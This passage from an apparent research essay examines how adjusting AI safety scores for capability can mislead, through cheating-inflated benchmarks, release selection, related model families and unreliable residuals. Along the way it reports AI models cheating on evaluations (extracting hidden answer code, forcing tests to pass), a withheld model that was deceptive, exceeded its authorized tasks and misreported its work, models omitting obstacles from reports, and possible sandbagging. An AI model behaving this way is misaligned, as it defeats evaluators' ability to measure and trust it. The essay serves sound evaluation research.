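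$$R=M-0.4\,(\theta+0.5M)=0.8M-0.4\theta.$$

The adjusted cheating score has a variance of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, and its correlation with true capability is −0.4/√0.8, or about −0.45. The adjustment created this correlation, since unadjusted cheating is uncorrelated with true capability.

Four invented models show what this does to individual scores.

| Model | True capability θ | Tendency to cheat M | Capability score C | Adjusted cheating R |
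|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alder | −1 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Beech | −1 | +1 | −0.5 | +1.2 |
| Holly | +1 | −1 | +0.5 | −1.2 |
| Yew | +1 | +1 | +1.5 | +0.4 |

Alder and Holly cheat equally little, but Holly looks much more honest after adjustment. High scores in this panel come partly from cheating, so the fitted line predicts more cheating at higher scores. Holly's higher score comes from ability, but the line still predicts more cheating from it than from Alder. Yew's ability also raises its predicted cheating, so it gets a far better adjusted score than Beech even though they cheat equally often.

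Matching models on the capability score C has the same flaw. Among models with the same C, those that cheat more have lower true capability θ, since θ = C − 0.5M.

Partial correlations can make unrelated behaviors look linked. Suppose a second safety test correlates at 0.8 with true capability and is unrelated to cheating. After adjusting for C, a researcher would find a partial correlation of −0.51 between the test and cheating, and might conclude that models that cheat also tend to be unsafe in other ways.

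If cheating adds kM to the score instead of 0.5M, the spurious correlation with true capability is −k/√(1+k²), which is −0.10 when k is 0.1 and −0.71 when k is 1. A longer capability test reduces purely random error but not this bias, as long as models can also cheat on the new questions.

Cheating probably depends on capability. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) gave agents difficult assignments and an opportunity to cheat, such as a file containing the answer. On matched tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of these opportunities than three newer models did, and cheated less often when they found one. This is weak evidence of a trend because it includes only two older models, and they differed greatly. GPT-5 cheated on 95% of the tasks that asked where a photograph was taken, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated on none of them.

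Adjusting for capability is more tempting when cheating really does depend on capability, but it still doesn't work. Suppose cheating correlates at 0.5 with true capability and also adds 0.5M to the score. A correct adjustment would leave no correlation between adjusted cheating and true capability, but the actual correlation is −0.33. More capable models cheat more in this example, yet after adjustment they appear to cheat less than expected.

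### How much cheating raises real scores

The size of the bias depends on the capability benchmark. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of cheating on offensive cybersecurity tasks, cites an audit of the hacking benchmark Cybench that found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%). Removing cheats at that rate would lower a score of 50% by only 1.7 points. At the other extreme, researchers at Berkeley built an agent that scored 100% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by forcing every test to report a pass. They did this to expose a weakness, so the result shows what is possible rather than typical.

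A model's overall tendency to cheat is also a poor guide to how inflated a particular score is. In *CheatBench*, GPT-6 Sol and Kimi K3 had similar overall cheating scores, about 72% and 70%. On the software engineering tasks, where cheating meant looking for an existing fix, Kimi K3 cheated on 53% and GPT-6 Sol on none. If the same pattern held on a coding benchmark used to measure capability, only Kimi K3's score would be inflated, and adjusting for capability would make Kimi K3 look more honest than GPT-6 Sol for no good reason.

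Phan and colleagues also count unsuccessful attempts as cheating, which is sensible for a measure of propensity. But only successful cheating raises a capability score, so the distortion is likely to be greatest for models that are good at cheating.

Multiple-choice exams that give the model no tools avoid most of these opportunities, although leaked questions remain a problem. Agent benchmarks would better suit a safety test for agents, but they often give models more to exploit. Researchers could also correct the scores, which Phan and colleagues note the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis already does for its coding-agent scores.

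### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task disallows. Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

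METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated these attempts. The table also shows how each estimate would affect an adjusted cheating rate, using invented figures. We assume that Sol cheats in 20% of runs, that other models with an 11.3-hour horizon cheat in 10%, and that the rate rises by 2 percentage points with every doubling of the horizon.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval | Expected cheating | Sol's adjusted cheating |
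|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 10% | +10 points |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 15.3% | +4.7 points |
| Successes | over 270 hours | – | over 19.2% | below +0.8 points |

Sol's behavior is the same in every row. With cheating counted as failure, it cheats twice as often as expected for its capability. With cheating counted as success, it looks nearly ordinary, because the cheating raises its horizon and therefore the rate that the line predicts. Discarding the cheating attempts gives an interval so wide that Sol's adjusted cheating could be anywhere from about +10 to −10 points. If the rate of cheating fell as horizons grew, these changes would go the other way. The table keeps the line fixed, but applying the same treatment to every model's cheating would move the line too.

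METR said it did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Part of the difficulty was the test suite, since only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. But scoring made far more difference here than some other sources of error. Counting Sol's cheating as success instead of failure changed its horizon by a factor of at least 24, while ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a large systematic error in the human completion times would change horizons by a factor of 2.3.

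The right treatment depends on when a model cheats. Suppose a model could honestly solve 60% of the tasks, cheats on 20% of all tasks, and always gets credit for those if nobody checks.

| When the model cheats | Score if cheating is failure | Score if runs are discarded | Score if cheating is success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| On tasks at random | 48% | 60% | 68% |
| Only on tasks it could not solve honestly | 60% | 75% | 80% |

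Discarding the cheating runs gives the correct 60% if the model cheats at random, while counting them as failures gives the correct figure if it cheats only when it would otherwise fail. Counting them as successes overstates the score in both cases. METR reported that discarding Sol's cheating runs left no data for several of the informative long tasks, so the cheating was probably not random. It also occurred on tasks where honest success is least likely, which supports METR's standard practice of counting cheating as failure.

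That practice is still imperfect, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. When cheating loses a model points it could have earned, the sign in the earlier formula changes. With C = θ − 0.5M, the adjusted cheating score is 0.8M + 0.4θ, which correlates at +0.45 with true capability, so capable models look more prone to cheating than they are.

The 270-hour figure is the least believable of the three as a measure of capability. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR also concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Anyone reporting an adjusted cheating rate for Sol should still give the results of all three treatments, because the choice between them can determine whether Sol looks unusual.

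METR has since added tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks make it easier to measure strong models, but evaluators still have to decide how to score a cheating attempt.

### Refusals and safety training

Safety training can lower a capability score by damaging the model's abilities or by making the model refuse harmless test questions it could have answered. Researchers call this loss of performance a *safety tax*.

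*Safety Tax* (2025) found that training models to reason made them more capable but less safe, and that safety training afterwards restored their safety but reduced their reasoning ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that, of the two safety datasets used in those experiments, the one that made models safer also reduced their general capability more.

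The survey defines the tax as an inevitable loss, which seems too strong. *SAVeR²* (2026), a proposed safety training method, instead measures the change in a model's reasoning score from before the training to after it, and counts a tax only if the score falls. The size of the loss also varies with the training method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a finding that safety training with shorter reasoning traces gives a better trade-off.

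When refusal training lowers a model's capability score, adjusting for that score can misstate the training's effect on safety. In the first section, Ash and Birch both scored 40 on capability, and Ash, which had extra refusal training, scored 10 points higher on safety. Suppose Ash would have scored 44 on capability without that training. If safety rises by half a point per capability point, Ash would have been 2 points safer than Birch even without the training. The training therefore made Ash only 8 points safer, and matching on the capability score measured after training overstates its effect by 2 points.

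This holds whether Ash lost ability or merely refused some harmless questions, but the 10 points mean different things in each case. If Ash lost ability, the training directly raised safety by 10 points and lowered it by 2 points by reducing capability. If Ash only became more reluctant to answer, it is still as capable as a model scoring 44, so the 10-point figure compares it with a weaker model.

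When safety rises with capability, anything that lowers a model's capability score raises its residual. A developer could therefore raise a model's adjusted safety score by making it refuse harmless exam questions, without changing how it handles harmful requests. If safety falls with capability, the same refusals lower the residual.

Refusals probably affect capability scores most when the test resembles misuse, as tests of hacking skill do. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested two OpenAI models on a simulated company network without the safeguards that normally stop models from helping with attacks. The institute still described the result as "a floor, not a ceiling." Mixing such results with scores from models that have their safeguards would make the refusing models look less capable than they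 are.

Deliberate underperformance also distorts the adjusted score, but in the opposite direction from leaked test questions. In a progress report, METR (2026) warns that capable models may moderate their performance on evaluations, and says it has improved its automated monitors for this. On the line 30 + 0.5C, a model that hides 10 points of capability raises its residual by 5 points. If the safety test measures deception, a model's deception score benefits more from the adjustment when the model hides more of its ability.

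A low score alone does not show whether a model is less capable or is deliberately underperforming, which is called sandbagging. When GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests, the blogger Zvi wrote in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that he worried about sandbagging, though more from a general concern than because of the scores.

### Adjusting for compute or model size instead

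Training compute (the amount of calculation used to make a model) and parameter count (the number of adjustable values inside it) are tempting alternatives to a capability score because refusing or cheating on a benchmark cannot change them. Developers also fix most of the compute, and usually the parameter count, before safety training begins.

However, both are weak stand-ins for capability. In Kearns's analysis, model size predicted only 47% of the variation in the general factor. If that figure held for true capability, adjusting for size would remove only as much of the variation in capability as adjusting for a score with a reliability of 0.47. The two safety tests in the second section, which are related only through capability, would still have a partial correlation of about 0.49.

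The next table applies this to the cheating example, where cheating adds 0.5M to the capability score. It shows the correlation between true capability and the cheating score before and after each adjustment. A perfect adjustment would give zero in both rows.

| True relation between cheating and capability | No adjustment | Adjusted for the inflated score | Adjusted for model size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
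| None | 0.00 | −0.45 | 0.00 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.33 | 0.28 |

Adjusting for model size gives the better result in both rows, though with less inflation, adjusting for the capability score would be better in the second. When cheating rises with capability, the two errors have opposite signs, because adjusting for size removes too little of capability's effect and adjusting for the inflated score removes too much. Reporting both adjustments helps because if a model cheats more than expected under each one, neither bias alone is likely to explain it.

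The relation between compute and capability also changes over time. METR examined internal data at Anthropic and estimated that, by October 2026, its models' capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration. A line fitted to older models would then underestimate the capability of new models at a given amount of compute. If safety rises with capability, the new models would look unusually safe for their compute, even if only their capability had improved.

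Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Compute figures are often confidential, so a panel restricted to models with published figures may exclude many of the strongest models. Parameter counts don't reflect how much data a model was trained on or how long it reasons before answering.

Adjusting for a covariate can make a causal estimate worse even when the covariate comes before training. Cinelli and colleagues call one such problem bias amplification. Suppose larger models and models from more cautious developers get more refusal training. Suppose also that neither the training nor size affects safety, but caution improves it in other ways. If size, caution and chance contribute equally to differences in the amount of training, a regression without size estimates the training's effect as 0.33.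 Adding size raises the estimate to 0.5, because caution accounts for a third of all the differences in training but half of those that remain after adjusting for size. In practice, size does affect safety through capability, so adjusting for it may remove one bias while enlarging another.

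## Which models are in the sample and how they are related

A reference panel contains only models that a developer chose to release and that someone managed to test, and many of them are closely related. Both facts can distort the observed relation between capability and safety, even when every score is accurate.

### Release can create a correlation

Suppose developers train many models whose capability C and safety S are unrelated. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The developers release a model only if C + S is above zero, so high capability can make up for poor safety and vice versa. Among the released models, the correlation between capability and safety is −0.47.

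To see why, write T for the sum C + S and D for the difference C − S. T and D are unrelated, and each has a variance of 2. The release rule removes the lower half of the distribution of T, which cuts its variance to 2(1 − 2/π), or about 0.73, and leaves D unchanged. Since C is (T + D)/2 and S is (T − D)/2, the correlation among released models is

$$\mathrm{corr}(C,S)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)-\mathrm{Var}(D)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(D)}=\frac{0.73-2}{0.73+2}\approx-0.47.$$

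A model with a capability of −1 is released only if its safety is above 1, and the released models at that capability have an average safety of 1.5. At a capability of 2, nearly every model is released, so the average safety of the released models is only 0.06.

Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician, described this effect in 1946. Two diseases that are unrelated in the general population can be associated among hospital patients, because either disease can lead to admission. In causal terms, admission is a collider, and so is a model's release when it depends on both capability and safety. Anyone who studies only released models is conditioning on release.

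The line fitted to the released models is 0.83 − 0.47C. A model with a capability of 2 and a safety of 0 has a residual of +0.11, while one with a capability of 0 and a safety of 0.5 has a residual of −0.33. These residuals are a reasonable description of the released models, because the first model is about as safe as others that are equally capable and the second is less safe than its equals in capability. But it would be wrong to conclude from them that capability makes models less safe, or that the first developer overcame some obstacle.

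The size of the bias depends on the release rule. The next table gives the slope of safety on capability among released models, in standard deviations of all trained models, for two values of the true slope.

| Developers release a model if | Slope if the true slope is 0 | Slope if the true slope is 0.6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Its capability is above average | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Its safety is above average | 0.00 | 0.28 |
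| Both are above average | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Either is above average | −0.30 | 0.25 |
| Their sum is above average | −0.47 | 0.18 |
| Their sum is in the top 10% | −0.71 | −0.19 |

Selecting models on capability alone doesn't change the slope, but it weakens the correlation. With a true slope of 0.6, the correlation falls from 0.60 to 0.41 when the sample includes only models of above-average capability. Ren and colleagues call a correlation low if it is below 0.40, and 0.41 is barely above that. A safety benchmark could therefore appear nearly unrelated to capability just because its designers tested only strong models.

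Releasing only models that meet a separate minimum for safety flattens any existing relation between capability and safety, but doesn't create one. The adjustment then removes too little of capability's effect, as it does when the capability score is noisy. Fitting the line to more released models doesn't correct this bias, because it comes from the absence of unreleased models.

### A model withheld for safety reasons

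In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, over safety concerns. This kept one of the most capable models out of public comparisons. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes internal tests in which the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to do. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It was also more capable at complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

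In this case, capability did not make up for poor safety. The decision resembles applying a minimum safety standard, and the missing model would have been in the high-capability, low-safety corner of a plot. Leaving out such a model makes the slope more positive.

Omitting one model from the sample, for example because its developer did not release it, can change whether another model looks safe or unsafe for its capability. The line fitted to the six invented models from the first section has a slope of 0.5, and Larch, with a capability of 80 and a safety score of 67, falls 3 points below it. Adding a seventh model with a capability of 90 and a safety score of 50 lowers the slope to 0.23 and puts Larch 4.8 points above the line.

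Other GPT-6.1 models did reach the public. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, in October and that GPT-6.1 Sol was also on sale. OpenAI says Terra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about limitations and obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in similar areas, so public data would give too favorable an impression of this generation in those areas.

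OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by Zvi, reports that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. A plot of the public Astra models would therefore show little change on most of these evaluations between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, and would leave out the intermediate version that OpenAI judged unfit for release.

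OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of its GPT-6.2 models after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse, according to the same system card. So developers can test a model, change it and test it again before anyone outside sees a score. If they stop once a model is safe enough, released models will differ less in safety than the models developers train, and any real relation between safety and capability will look weaker than it is.

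One announced case can't show how often developers drop models, since they may do so without telling anyone. Digital Trends also reports that OpenAI had difficulty keeping an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. If that trade-off is general, the true slope for this kind of safety is negative, and a minimum standard for release would make it look much weaker. For example, if the true slope were −0.6 and only models of above-average safety were released, the slope among released models would be −0.28.

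### Related models are not independent observations

Biologists often plot one trait against another across species to see whether the two evolve together. *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (Felsenstein, 1985) explains how kinship between species can make these plots misleading. In its example, 40 species form two groups of 20 close relatives. If the two groups' ancestors happened to differ in both traits, the species form two separate clusters on the plot and provide little more than a single comparison, between the two ancestors. A line through both clusters can still look highly significant, even if the traits are unrelated within each cluster.

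The same thing happens with 20 fine-tuned versions of one base model and 20 of another. Suppose the families' averages differ by two within-family standard deviations in both capability and safety, and the two scores are unrelated within each family. If the more capable family is also the safer one, capability and safety correlate at 0.5 across all 40 models, and the usual test gives a p-value of about 0.001. The correlation would be −0.5, and equally significant, if the more capable family were the less safe one.

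Most panels contain more than two families, so the loss of information is less extreme. With families of equal size m, the variance of a fitted slope is larger than the usual formula implies by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\,\rho_C\,\rho_R,$$

where ρ_C is the correlation between relatives' capability scores and ρ_R the correlation between their residuals. For 40 models in ten families of four, with both correlations at 0.7, the factor is about 2.5. The panel then tells us about as much as 16 independent models would.

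Kinship can also hide the relation of interest. Here are three invented families, each with a small and a large model.

| Family | Small model: capability, safety | Large model: capability, safety | Average capability, safety |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 30, 50 | 50, 44 | 40, 47 |
| Second | 50, 62 | 70, 56 | 60, 59 |
| Third | 70, 74 | 90, 68 | 80, 71 |

In every family, the large model is 20 points more capable and 6 points less safe, so the slope within families is −0.3. But the more capable families are safer on average, and the slope across family averages is +0.6. The slope of a line fitted to all six models is a weighted average of the two. Differences between families account for 73% of the variation in capability, so the overall slope is 0.73 × 0.6 + 0.27 × (−0.3), or about 0.35.

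A developer using this line for the second family would expect a model 20 points more capable to be about 7 points safer, but the family's large model is 6 points less safe. In each family, the large model's residual is 13 points lower than the small model's, more than twice the actual gap in their safety scores.

The slope within families better predicts what happens when a developer scales up its own training method. The slope between families may instead reflect differences between developers, such as wealthy ones spending more on both computing power and safety staff. But a buyer who knows only the capability score of a model from an unfamiliar developer would predict its safety better from the line fitted to all the models than from the slope within families.

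Felsenstein's remedy was to analyze differences between close relatives. Each difference arose after their lineages split, so it is independent of the others. He scaled these differences by the time available for them to develop. The three families above would give three differences within families and two between them.

Language models fit this method less well because it requires a known family tree, and developers often don't say which base model they started from. Even models with the same version number, such as GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol, don't necessarily share a base model. Lineages can also merge, as when someone combines the weights of two models or trains one model on another's answers.

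### Contributors to an open leaderboard

Related models are especially common on open leaderboards, where anyone can submit a modified version of a public model. Hardy and colleagues note that many of the more than 4,000 models in their data are fine-tunes, merges or compressed copies of a few base models. They call this pseudo-replication and warn that it makes estimates look more precise than they are and skews results toward the dominant model families.

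Differences between contributors (the sources of submissions) accounted for 8.6% of the variance in scores, architecture for 4.2% and type of post-training for 1.9%. Another 43% came from some benchmarks being harder than others, which doesn't affect comparisons between models tested on the same benchmarks. Excluding that 43%, contributors account for about 15% of the remaining variance.

The contributor category reflects differences in documentation, in whether a model remains available, and in unrecorded training data, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of a developer's skill. It also concerns capability benchmarks, so it doesn't show how similar related models are in safety. The main lesson for a capability adjustment is that models from the same source tend to share whatever raises or lowers their scores.

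Hardy and colleagues also found that the relation between a model's size and its scores varies widely across benchmarks, contributors and the other groupings. The squared average slope was 1.12 times the variance of the slopes. Larger models score higher on average, but if the slopes follow a normal distribution, about one in seven is negative. Differences between contributors accounted for 17% of the variation in slopes.

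### A panel that grew from 7 models to 41

The audit by Wang and colleagues is useful here because they reported how their results changed as they added models. Their main panel has up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 by nine organizations. Six are from OpenAI, and Anthropic, Google and Cohere have one each. Eighteen models had usable results on all three main safety benchmarks: AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge. In R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. For the capability composite described in the first section, they gave every model the same 500 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA questions. The adjusted correlations below use the rank method described in that section.

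An early result from seven models suggested a trade-off, as models that were better at recognizing harmless records in R-Judge did worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random sets of seven drawn from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about what unrelated rankings would produce. The 18-model correlation was also sensitive to which models were included, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which organization was left out.

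The relation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks was also unstable. Wang and colleagues added models in two stages, for a total of 41 models from 12 organizations. Of these models, 40 had usable results in these scenarios.

| Models | Number | Correlation of capability with safety |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original panel | 21 | −0.44 |
| First addition | 6 | +0.54 |
| Second addition | 13 | +0.01 |
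| All models | 40 | −0.16 |

The interval for the original correlation runs from −0.85 to +0.09, and the interval for all 40 models runs from −0.54 to +0.22, so neither panel establishes whether the correlation is positive or negative. A different mix of organizations does not seem to explain the change. When Wang and colleagues drew sets of 21 models from the larger pool, keeping the original mix of organizations, the median correlation was −0.17. Newer models may behave differently, but random variation is enough to explain the change.

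The correlations within organizations also vary in sign. The table lists the six organizations with at least four models, starting with the most negative correlation in the blackmail scenarios.

| Organization | Models | Capability and safety in the blackmail scenarios | Capability and jailbreak safety |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
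| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Weighted average | | −0.14 | +0.26 |

This is weak evidence that scaling makes some developers' models safer and others' less safe, because two unrelated rankings of four models have a correlation of at least 0.4 in either direction 75% of the time. A perfect reversal like Mistral's happens by chance one time in 24. The averages near zero are consistent with no relation anywhere or with strong relations that cancel out.

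Differences between organizations are easier to see. At roughly the same capability, o3-mini scored 0.99 on safety in the blackmail scenarios, Grok-4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. After adjustment for capability, organization accounted for about 34% of the variation in blackmail safety and 57% in jailbreak safety. A line fitted to capability alone leaves out organization, so models from the same organization will tend to fall on the same side of it.

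Because models from the same organization are related, Wang and colleagues resampled organizations instead of individual models to calculate the interval of +0.17 to +0.97 around the adjusted +0.72 correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety. They drew eight organizations with replacement from the eight in the data, included all of an organization's models each time it was drawn, and recomputed the correlation. Only 6,435 different draws are possible when order doesn't matter, so they could cover all of them instead of relying on a random sample.

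That interval supports a positive association but leaves its strength uncertain. Of the nine adjusted correlations, only the +0.72 stood out. A test that shuffled residuals among models gave p-values of 0.11 or higher for the other eight. Wang and colleagues call all their analyses exploratory because they planned later stages after seeing earlier results and their written plans have no independent timestamps.

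### Missing results are rarely random

Some models drop out of a sample because they can't complete a test or because the software can't parse their answers. Such failures often depend on capability, as in InjecAgent, where weaker models tended to produce more invalid output.

For a single model, one can calculate how much invalid output could matter. If a share v of the output is valid and the model resists a share r of the attacks in that part, its true resistance lies between

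$$vr \quad\text{and}\quad vr+(1-v).$$

The range of each model's possible scores is as wide as its share of invalid output. Nova-Pro's output was 92% valid, and its score lies between 55.3% and 63.7%. Llama-3.1-8B's output was only 38.7% valid, and its score lies between 12.3% and 73.7%, so the data can't show which model is more resistant.

Dropping the invalid runs gives an accurate score if those runs would have turned out like the valid ones. They may not, for example if a model refuses in plain text when the software expects a structured command. Suppose a model faces 100 attacks. It produces valid output in 60 runs and resists the attack in 30 of them. It also resists in 30 of the 40 invalid runs, but uses the wrong format. Dropping the invalid runs gives a score of 50%, although the model resists 60% of the attacks.

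As with release, if the chance that a whole model is missing depends only on its capability score, the line fitted to the remaining models is still right on average, provided the true relationship between capability and safety is linear. If that chance also depends on how safe the model is, the line is biased.

Wang and colleagues' study is missing results for several reasons. They required at least 90% valid verdicts on R-Judge, which excluded Qwen3-32B from the original panel. GPT-5, a later addition, gave valid verdicts only 20.1% of the time, so weak models were not the only ones to drop out. They attribute several other exclusions to incompatibility between their software and the services they used to access the models. For Command-R, it is unclear from their records whether the model or the connection failed on AgentHarm.

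Wang and colleagues checked how much two missing models could affect the +0.72 correlation. Command-R and Qwen-2.5-7B had jailbreak scores but no usable AgentHarm result, so the researchers tried every combination of AgentHarm scores for the two, in steps of one percentage point. The adjusted correlation was always positive and ranged from +0.46 to +0.78. But when they gave both models a safety score of 0.90, the interval from resampling organizations ran from −0.22 to +0.90, which includes zero, so the two missing models are enough to make the main result uncertain.

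Comparing adjusted correlations can be misleading when they are calculated on different sets of models. InjecAgent resistance had an adjusted correlation of +0.28 with safety in the blackmail scenarios across all 21 models with the necessary scores, but +0.47 across the 18 models common to every test. The change came entirely from omitting three models, so researchers should compare correlations on the same models before explaining why one is higher.

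### Multilevel models and resampling by developer

A multilevel model handles kinship by estimating differences between families and differences within them at the same time. For model i in family j, one useful version is

$$S_{ij}=\alpha+\beta_B\,\bar C_j+\beta_W\,(C_{ij}-\bar C_j)+u_j+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here C̄_j is the family's average capability, β_B is the slope between families and β_W is the slope within them. u_j is how much more or less safe the whole family is than its capability implies, and ε_ij is the individual model's residual. For the three invented families above, the regression recovers slopes of +0.6 and −0.3. If a researcher enters only the raw capability score, the regression estimates a single slope that blends the two.

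The model also pulls uncertain family estimates toward zero. A family's estimated u_j is the average deviation of its models multiplied by

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n_j},$$

where τ² is the variance between families, σ² the variance within them and n_j the number of models in the family. If the two variances are equal, a family with one model keeps half of its deviation and a family with eight keeps 89%. A developer with a single excellent score therefore gets less credit than one with eight excellent scores. Hardy and colleagues include contributor effects of this kind so that repeated submissions from one source do not count as independent evidence.

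Both this model and resampling by developer are still limited by the number of developers in the panel. With ten developers, the slope between developers is estimated from only ten pairs of averages. If those averages correlate at 0.5, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.19 to 0.86, even if each developer has a hundred models. The estimate of how much developers differ is also imprecise. If the estimated standard deviation between developers is 10 points, the true value could easily be anywhere from 7 to 18.

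Resampling tends to understate this uncertainty. For a simple average over ten equally weighted developers with normally distributed scores, the usual bootstrap interval is about 18% too narrow, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 90% of the time. For a correlation, the error could be larger or smaller. With eight developers, as in the +0.72 result, each is missing from about a third of the resamples, so the interval can depend heavily on a few of them.

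Letting each developer have its own slope is harder still, because some slopes would rest on only four models. Noise in the capability score can also make the slopes within and between families differ when the true slopes are the same. Suppose the true slope is 0.5 everywhere and the score has a reliability of 0.8 within families. The estimated slope within families would be 0.4. Averaging four models per family cancels much of the noise, so if the families' true averages have a variance of 100 and individual scores vary around them with the same variance, the slope between families would be 0.48. A small gap between the two slopes can therefore come from noise alone, although this kind of noise can't give them different signs.

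Both methods also require the researcher to define the families correctly. Grouping by developer treats two models from one company as related even if they have different base models, and treats two companies' versions of the same public base model as unrelated. Researchers can run the analysis once grouped by developer and once grouped by base model, where base models are known, to see whether the grouping changes the results.

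Even perfect grouping would leave some developer-level problems. If the developers with the most capable models also have the largest safety teams, the effects of capability and team size are hard to separate with only ten developers. Comparing models within each developer avoids this problem but can't explain why developers differ. Neither method can correct for models that developers never released. If companies withhold capable but unsafe models, every family in the panel may lack such models, and resampling the families will reproduce that gap in every draw.

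## Ranking models by residuals and analyzing residuals further

Publishing a ranking of models by their residuals creates problems even when the reference panel is well chosen. Each residual contains random error from both the safety test and the capability test, while the adjustment removes true differences between models that both scores reflect. Residuals are therefore less reliable than the original safety scores, sometimes much less.

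### How reliable a residual is

Put both scores in standard units, so that each has a variance of 1. The slope of the fitted line then equals r, the correlation between the safety score and the capability score, and the residual is R = S − rC. Write ρ_S for the reliability of the safety score and λ, as before, for that of the capability score. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, r comes entirely from true differences, so the true part of the residual has a variance of ρ_S + r²λ − 2r². The whole residual has a variance of 1 − r². The reliability of the residual is therefore

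$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho_S+r^2\lambda-2r^2}{1-r^2}.$$

| Correlation r between safety and capability | ρ_R if ρ_S = 0.85 and λ = 0.90 | ρ_R if ρ_S = 0.95 and λ = 0.97 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.81 |

Residuals lose the most reliability when safety and capability correlate strongly, which is also when people most want to adjust for capability. With a reliability of 0.41, a model 10 points above the regression line would, on average, be only about 4 points above it if someone repeated both tests with new questions.

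Ranking models by such residuals can separate very few of them. Suppose safety scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the reliabilities in the middle column. Two models' raw scores must then differ by about 16 points for the gap to exceed test error at the 95% level, and about 45% of pairs differ by that much. At r = 0.8, residuals must differ by about 19 points, even though they vary much less than raw scores, and only about 13% of pairs do.

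The reliability of the residual depends on the benchmark. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, the official score on R-Judge had a split-half reliability of 0.96 and a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, which had the same reliability. The formula gives 0.85 for the residual, which is good enough for a rough ranking. For the blackmail and leaking scenarios, the estimated reliability was only 0.70, because models' scores on the two kinds of scenario were only moderately correlated. Scores on these scenarios had a correlation of −0.44 with capability, so the residual's reliability would be about 0.62. These figures are approximations, since the study reports rank correlations and split-half reliability doesn't account for errors that both halves share.

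High reliability doesn't guarantee a stable top group. AgentHarm's split-half reliability was also 0.96, but when Wang and colleagues resampled its 44 tasks, before any adjustment for capability, a model in the top quarter stayed there only 79% of the time.

### The dispute over residual gain scores

Psychologists met this problem when they tried to measure learning. A *residual gain* is a pupil's score after a course minus the score predicted from a test taken before it. Tucker, Damarin and Messick (1966), in *A Base-Free Measure of Change*, reprinted the reliability formula above and warned against trusting a high value. In one of their examples, the first and second tests had reliabilities of 0.49 and 0.88 and correlated at 0.389. The ordinary residual had a reliability of 0.77. Correcting the slope for error in the first test made it steeper and lowered the residual's reliability to 0.56.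 The ordinary residual was more reliable because it removed too little of what the first test measured, and the part that remained was repeatable. A capability-adjusted safety score can likewise look reliable because it still contains repeatable differences in capability.

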